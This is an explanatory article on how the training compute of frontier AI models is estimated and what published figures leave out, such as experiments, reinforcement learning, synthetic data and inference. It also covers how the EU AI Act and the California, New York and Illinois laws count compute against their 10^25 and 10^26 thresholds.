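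There are at least two outside guesses of the compute used to train Claude Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt puts Mythos Preview at 10^27 FLOP. Nesov gives 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a large model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5", and possibly GPT-5.5 as well. Nesov first estimated what a leading company could have trained and served on the available hardware, then matched the result to a model.

His figure also predates Anthropic's statement of December 2026 that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26. Part of the argument in the discussion under Nesov's post is that Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the pretraining compute of Opus 4. Nesov has since cut his estimate for the Opus 4 series to 7.3×10^25. If the fourfold limit still holds, Mythos 5 used at most about 3×10^26, which leaves Grok 4 ahead. If Greenblatt is right, Anthropic took the record in the spring of 2026. The public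 evidence does not settle which of these accounts is correct.

The Epoch AI material used for the table of records has no figures for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the Grok models trained on Colossus 2. For the Grok models, the hardware sets an upper limit. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents and could perform about 4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But SpaceX rents part of it to Anthropic, and the rest has to serve users as well as train models. A successor to Grok 4 could be several times larger than Grok 4 or no larger.

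### Is the largest run still growing fivefold a year?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling about every five months. Compute for notable models of all kinds has grown a little more slowly, by 4.4 times a year since 2010. Most of the growth in frontier runs since 2018 has probably come from using more chips, though longer runs and faster hardware have also contributed. The cost of the largest runs has risen more slowly than their compute, by about 2.4 times a year.

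The records in the table fit this trend well until early 2025. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and almost exactly fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3. Grok 4, five months later, used only 9% more compute than Grok-3, when the trend would have nearly doubled it. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the interval is short and records come in jumps.

The later data are too limited to test the trend properly. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the fivefold rate mostly describes earlier years. Nesov's estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP, if it is right for a model of June 2026, implies growth of 2.2 times a year since Grok-3, or 3.6 times a year since GPT-4. Both rates are below the interval, but they compare single record runs, while Epoch AI fits its trend to many frontier models, so slower growth in the largest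 runs need not mean that the whole group has slowed.

The chip estimates are another reason to doubt that the record kept pace. Fivefold growth from Grok-3 would have brought the largest run to about 4×10^27 FLOP by June 2026. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, such a run would need 1.15 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. That is nearly as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and two-thirds as many as OpenAI had. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips needed, and a longer run would lower it further, so a developer could have managed it by taking chips away from experiments and paying customers.

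OpenAI's total computing power, by contrast, grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If growth in the largest runs has slowed, the more likely cause is how companies allocated their chips, since the supply of chips was still growing almost as fast as training compute had been.

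## What does the figure for a training run leave out?

A published compute figure usually describes one final training run, the one that produced the released model. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 is typical. It covers only pretraining, training on longer passages (119,000 hours) and post-training (5,000 hours). At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the total comes to about $5.6 million. It excludes the experiments DeepSeek ran to learn how to set up the final run. Such figures also leave out abandoned runs and the computing used to generate training data with other models and to answer users' questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) is part of the final run, but outsiders often have no figure for it.

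### Experiments and abandoned runs

Before a developer commits months of chip time to a large run, it trains many smaller models to learn which designs, data and settings work. Some of these runs fail, and some produce models that the developer never releases. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the benefits of RL grow with compute, gives a rare published count of the compute used across a whole project. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, of which the largest run took 100,000. Testing a single design choice could take 16,000.

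At AI companies, the final run can be a smaller part of the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development (R&D) with the cost of their final runs. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
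|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai (the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu) disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the training compute of the companies' models mostly from Epoch AI's database and converted it into money:

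cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They matched each spending period with the models released about three months later, because companies pay for training well before they release a model. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they counted the base model's compute only once.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization, 15–35% for pretraining, and the assumed price, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining the highest price with the lowest utilization would roughly double the estimates, to 49% for MiniMax and 27% for Z.ai. MiniMax's share also depends on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the spending total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's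 true share may be lower than 12.3% because its disclosure covers fees to outside computing services but omits the cost of its own hardware.

OpenAI's figures come from documents seen by journalists, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI, the documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the latter cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill for 2024 $2 billion. Assuming four years instead would raise total R&D compute to $7 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 7%. Most of the $480 million for final runs probably went on GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for that model's chips, training time and chip prices gives a cost of about $390 million.

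Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix the problem. If a company spent 10% of its R&D budget on final runs at 40% utilization, and the other 90% on experiments at 20%, the final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

An analyst can't correct for this by multiplying every model's compute by five or ten. As Epoch AI points out, the research behind GPT-5 probably also helped OpenAI with later models, so there is no clear way to divide that research among the models.

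### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 with roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

Continuing the 100-fold pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. The run would probably have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for its users.

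But OpenAI had already managed a run the size of GPT-4.5's, so a shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why it chose a smaller one. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a better use of compute. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, while adding only about 1% as much compute.

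In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold cut is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and some people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. The lower cost of running a smaller model may also have mattered,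 but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

The size of the drop in compute is uncertain because the figures for both models are outside estimates. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5×10^25 FLOP, and it thinks the total was probably below 10^26. Much of the uncertainty comes from RL, which Epoch AI estimates took between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining. If pretraining took 3×10^25 FLOP, for example, the total would be between 3.3×10^25 and 9×10^25 FLOP.

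Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, is too close to the GPT-5 estimate to be good evidence of which model used more compute. The hardware evidence is much stronger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train GPT-4.5. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6×10^26. The imputed figure therefore looks too low, and GPT-5 probably used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5.

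OpenAI's total development compute probably still rose in 2025, even though its final training runs used less compute. Its projected R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This spending included the experiments behind the new post-training methods.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, RL compute grows tenfold every four months, so RL that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. At that point, tripling RL compute would double the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but the prediction is hard to check without a compute figure for the model.

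### Why is reinforcement learning harder to count?

For pretraining, an outsider needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens. RL involves three kinds of work, and a developer can change the amount of one without changing the others. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, write the total as

RL compute = generating attempts + updating the model + scoring attempts

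In the main experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems before an update. Each attempt could run to about 14,000 tokens, so the model could generate about 11 million tokens in one batch.

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the developer trains on every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, but it can still take most of the chip time. In pretraining, the whole passage already exists, so chips can process its tokens together. When a model writes, it has to finish one token before it can start the next, and the chips spend much of their time reading parameters from memory. If generation runs at 5% utilization and training at 35%, generation takes 70% of the chip time and overall utilization is 14%.

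Chips can also sit idle. Khatri and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one group of chips generates attempts while another updates the model, and each may have to wait for the other. The researchers reached the same performance with less compute by having the first group keep generating attempts while new parameters arrived.

Not every attempt leads to an update, either. The training method compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues filter out such problems, but only after the chips have generated the answers. An estimate based only on the tokens used for updates would leave out that computation.

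Scoring takes almost no compute when a simple program checks the answer, but much more when another model judges each step of the reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which needs more than twice as much arithmetic to read a token as the smaller model needs to write one. The best results came from using about 72% of the RL compute for updates with simple checks and about 44% with the judge. The share was lower with the judge because judging used part of the same budget. These were small experiments on one family of models, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier training. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report all three amounts along with the total.

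Without those details, analysts have to guess the utilization, and their guesses vary a lot. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for RL in the main text of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. For a run with known chip-hours, assuming 20% instead of 1% makes the compute estimate 20 times larger.

### How large is RL compared with pretraining?

The published comparisons range from almost nothing to several times the pretraining compute.

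| Model | Released | RL or post-training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | chip-hours, all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | chip-hours, RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 5% | chip-hours, RL |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10–200% | outside estimate, RL |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | more than 100% | developer's statement, all post-training |
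| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | about 570% | developer's statement, all later training |

The R1-Zero figure comes from Khatri and colleagues. The R1 figure comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training methods, which compares 147,000 chip-hours of RL with 2.8 million for the base model. The RL share for R1 would be lower if measured in FLOP, because RL uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilization, 147,000 hours on H800s is about 5×10^22 FLOP, or 1.6% of DeepSeek-V3's operation count.

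Khatri and colleagues also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok 4. Those comparisons show how fast RL compute grew, but not how large it was. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models, it allowed for RL compute between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute.

The two highest figures come from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that it increased RL 20-fold over the previous version, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 and put 85% of the total compute into further training and RL. An estimate that counted only the compute of Kimi K2.5 would therefore be too low by a factor of almost seven.

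Cursor gives no FLOP figures and doesn't explain how it counted, and its 85% figure includes training other than RL. It also builds specialized models from pretrained ones. Its models are good evidence that post-training can exceed pretraining, but weaker evidence that it does so at OpenAI or Google.

Research on how best to split compute between pretraining and RL doesn't yet show how the frontier companies will divide theirs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares 400 ways of dividing each compute budget and finds that the best share for RL rises with the budget. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that the best share rises and then falls, with pretraining always the largest part. The second result comes from a simplified mathematical model and may not apply well to real language models, but it is a reason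 not to assume RL's share will keep growing.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. In distillation, a smaller "student" model benefits from the training compute of a stronger "teacher" as well as its own. Epoch AI leaves open whether the student's total should include the teacher's training compute.

An invented example shows how much the figure for a training run can leave out. A company pretrains a student model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2×10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning brings the total to 8×10^24 FLOP. Some of the training text came from a teacher model with 400 billion active parameters, which generated 4 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best half. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 4 trillion took 3.2×10^24 FLOP. The company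 had earlier trained the teacher on 20 trillion tokens, using 4.8×10^25 FLOP.

| What the total includes | Training compute |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 8.0×10^24 FLOP |
| The above, plus writing the synthetic data | 1.1×10^25 FLOP |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 5.9×10^25 FLOP |

The first total is the natural one for checking how long the company's chips were working on the student. The second includes everything the company did specifically to make this student. The third best indicates how much compute a newcomer would need to build the same model from nothing, and it is more than seven times the first. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between the first and second totals, so whether a legal duty applies could depend on which total the legal definition uses.

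The third total can count the same compute more than once. If the company used the teacher for four students, adding all of the teacher's training compute to each student's total would count that 4.8×10^25 FLOP four times. Assigning a quarter to each student would make this student's total 2.3×10^25 FLOP, but that total would change whenever the company used the teacher for another student.

The calculation is harder still when the teacher belongs to another company. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, according to Denain and Wu. MiniMax would not know how much compute Anthropic had used, so it could not work out the third total even if a regulator asked. Outsiders may not know that distillation took place. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu regard this as very weak evidence, because the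 model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

Developers sometimes say whether they used a larger model to train a smaller one. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had not trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any way that "involved a larger or more expensive model". If so, the figure for that model doesn't leave out the compute for training a larger one, which is the largest of the possible additions, though it may leave out smaller ones.

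### Compute spent while the model is in use

Developers train a model once, but running it takes compute every time someone uses it. The student in the example uses about 6×10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering, it uses about 100 times as much, but its training compute is the same.

With enough users, a model's inference soon takes more compute than its training did. If a billion people each used the student model to generate 5,000 tokens a day, inference would take 6×10^23 FLOP daily and exceed the model's training compute in about two weeks. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, nearly four times the estimated cost of its final training runs. The $1.8 billion probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

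A developer can improve results either by training a model more or by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more inference. Replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning (RL). RL can also teach a model to do things it could not do with any amount of inference. Epoch AI was less convinced that inference would remain expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and it thought there was little data on how much additional RL improves results.

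A FLOP count is also a poor measure of how much inference a company can provide, because memory and the connections between chips limit how fast models generate text. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes both factors, while the chips' total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

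## Which laws use compute thresholds, and how do they count?

The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which AI models and developers have extra legal duties. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. The laws also differ in which operations they count, so a model's total can vary from one law to another.

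| Law | Threshold | Operations counted | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Those that directly update the model's parameters | Provider of each model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | In application since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
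| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | All that contribute to capabilities, including making private synthetic data | Provider of each such model | Notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Developers of frontier models, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report for each model; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
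| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Probably as in California | As in California | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Probably as in California | As in California | Similar to California's, plus annual outside audits of large developers | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

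### How the EU's 10^25 threshold works

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread widely. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Its provider then has to comply unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise. (The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market under its own name, usually the developer.)

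The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, coordinated outside experts whose work informed the guidelines and included a report on compute thresholds.

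A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. Developers reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 may have to give notice months before the model exists. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method, so the Commission should be receiving numbers that outside trackers have to guess.

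With its notification, the provider can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks despite its training compute. The most direct argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider has to support this with evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep managing. The duties continue while the Commission reviews the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must give notice again if the facts change substantially.

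Rebuttals may become more common as the largest models grow. The Commission doesn't treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, and it considers how far a model is above the threshold. A new model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP would have used about a fortieth of Grok 4's compute, so its provider could plausibly argue that it wasn't among the most advanced models. The argument would fail if better algorithms had brought its scores close to theirs.

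The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and compute. Six months after designation, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can also act when it discovers a systemic-risk model that the provider did not report, and the provider may face a fine.

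### Has the EU changed the threshold or published a list of models?

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes certain details of a law without new legislation.

In July 2025, before the duties began to apply, France and Germany were reportedly pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis (2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). As of April 2026, the Commission reportedly still hadn't committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated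 regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026. It includes amendments up to 27 July, when a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus took effect. There is no sign that the Commission has changed the figure since.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (text at activeMind.legal). It is unclear whether the Commission had published a list by December 2026. Outsiders could compare the official count from such a list with Epoch AI's 33 models. The two would not match exactly, because the Commission can add models below 10^25 and accept rebuttals for models above it.

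The Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act but not the duties of model providers. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this later deadline probably applies to most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

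The Commission has started to use its powers. In October 2026 it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety and security measures, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Epoch AI lists only 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, so many more may have passed the threshold since mid-2025, or the Commission may also have questioned companies below it. The Commission did not name the companies, and a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

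### When is a model "general-purpose"?

The AI Act's basic duties apply to every general-purpose model, whether or not it poses systemic risks. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard for a developer to measure. The Commission therefore considers a model probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

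The indicator can be wrong in either direction. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. It produces text and exceeds the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but it isn't general-purpose because it can perform only one task. A model trained with less compute than the threshold would be general-purpose if it were unusually versatile.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because the Act's preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters, and models of that size typically take about that much compute to train. The relationship between size and compute is loose, though. Among the eight examples in the guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5×10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million took 1.3×10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

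One of the eight is an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got about 1.1×10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold. At 40%, the result would have been about 8.6×10^22, just below it.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must cover the computing resources used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

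### What counts toward the European total

Under the guidelines, a provider applying the 10^23 indicator counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To check whether a model has passed 10^25, the provider has to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The broad total includes the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it merges several models or starts from existing weights, it also counts the compute used to train them.

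The provider can leave out compute used for evaluations, recomputation to save memory, and research that helps only because people learn from it, including failed experiments. It can also leave out compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers, and the teacher models used in distillation.

These rules determine how to count compute for the invented student model from the section on what a training figure leaves out. Training the student took 8.0×10^24 FLOP, and generating synthetic data with its teacher took another 3.2×10^24. If the data is private, the European total is 1.1×10^25, and the provider has to notify the Commission. The 4.8×10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher doesn't count, but all of it would have if the developer had made the student from the teacher's weights instead of its text.

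Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The general rule seems to cover the compute used to generate a model's attempts during this stage, since the model learns from them. Running a reward model to score the attempts probably counts for the same reason, even though training the reward model doesn't. A provider that calculated its total from the tokens used in parameter updates would leave out both the generation and the scoring.

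Providers can choose their own estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe the operation-counting and hardware methods, and their hardware formula includes utilization. The 19% difference between the two methods for Llama 3.1 405B would fit within that margin. But providers near the 10^25 FLOP threshold need to be more careful, because any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP could meet the accuracy requirement and still be on the wrong side of the threshold.

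The guidelines recommend the 6ND formula for some large dense models. A footnote describes a model as large enough if it has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Almost any language model meets that condition, even Llama 3.1 405B on passages of 131,072 tokens, for which 6ND misses more than half of the operations. The footnote seems to contain a mistake, because the guidelines cite a scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues for the formula, and the similar condition in that paper uses the width of the network's layers, which is far smaller than the parameter count.

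The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run, including work after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. If OpenAI built o1 by further training GPT-4o, the two would be one model under the guidelines, although Epoch AI lists them separately.

### What happens when another company modifies a model?

A company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that it took more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

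Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, reaching that limit would take 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used. This would require about 9 million H100-hours at 40% utilization and cost about $18 million at $2 an hour. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens would take only 2.4×10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute.

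Because Llama 3.1 405B was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would use the broad counting rule. If the modifier used 1.1×10^25 FLOP to train the model and another 3×10^24 to generate private synthetic data, its total would be 1.4×10^25 FLOP. It would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission and evaluate the risks. Its documentation and copyright duties would cover only the modification.

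If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, or 3.3×10^22 if it doesn't. Someone who knew nothing about the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B would therefore face a limit about a quarter as high as the one for someone who had read Meta's paper. An outside estimate like Epoch AI's could change whether a modifier has legal duties.

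The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion at the time. That appears to be changing, since the further training that produced Cursor's Composer 2.5 took more than five times as much compute as training the original model. If Composer 2.5 is general-purpose and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is its provider under this rule.

The one-third rule may also leave a gap just above 10^25. Suppose a company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another company trains it further with 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, but the second company used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider, and the first company isn't responsible for the modification. On this reading, neither company would have to notify the Commission, although a single company doing the same work would.

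### Where does the American figure of 10^26 come from?

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

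That month, the outgoing Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have restricted exports of the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. It is unclear whether any federal agency has since adopted a new compute threshold.

The three state laws kept both the number and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's Act mentions only floating-point operations, but the Commission's guidelines tell providers to count all operations equally. A developer that trained partly in integer arithmetic, which some chips can do faster, would clearly have to count those operations in California, and would find it hard to argue otherwise in the EU.

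### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers frontier models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general use, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can become a frontier model after release if further training takes it past the threshold.

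The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, which according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* include a frontier model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. California's legislature recognized that its threshold might not be enough. According to the findings in the law, as copied in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may also pose significant risks in future and require more legislation.

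New York's RAISE Act originally set thresholds for both compute and cost. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered smaller models distilled from those models if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. At 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs about $140 million. That is above the $100 million threshold, but the cost test would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

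A 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the spending test for large developers with a revenue test. A developer now counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

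According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended definition of a frontier model depends on the model's own training compute. A distilled model trained with much less than 10^26 operations would therefore no longer be a frontier model. The law also excludes companies that only use or host other developers' models.

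New York's law still differs from California's. Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, point out that developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours in New York but have 15 days in California. They also note that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office might use that power to specify which operations count.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main new requirement is an annual independent audit, which no other American law had required of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

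### Duties for a model and duties for a developer

These state laws apply to developers that train a frontier model. New York defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a Wiley client alert. A single training run above 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. Some duties then apply to each frontier model, and others to the company as a whole.

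The main model-level duty is the transparency report. In Illinois, it includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer must publish a report for each new frontier model, but not for its smaller models.

The developer-level duties apply mostly to companies above $500 million in revenue. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer in Illinois must publish a framework and update it every year. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and manages the risks of using its frontier models internally. A start-up with less revenue that trained a frontier model would still have to produce transparency reports, but would not need the framework or the audits.

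In the EU, a provider has to meet the duties for every model above the threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. It can use one copyright policy for all its models, but training one very large model doesn't put its smaller ones in the systemic-risk class.

### Counting a model near 10^26

Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations to pretrain a model, 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2×10^25 to generate private synthetic data for the training.

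| Operations counted | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9×10^25 | No |
| Pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |

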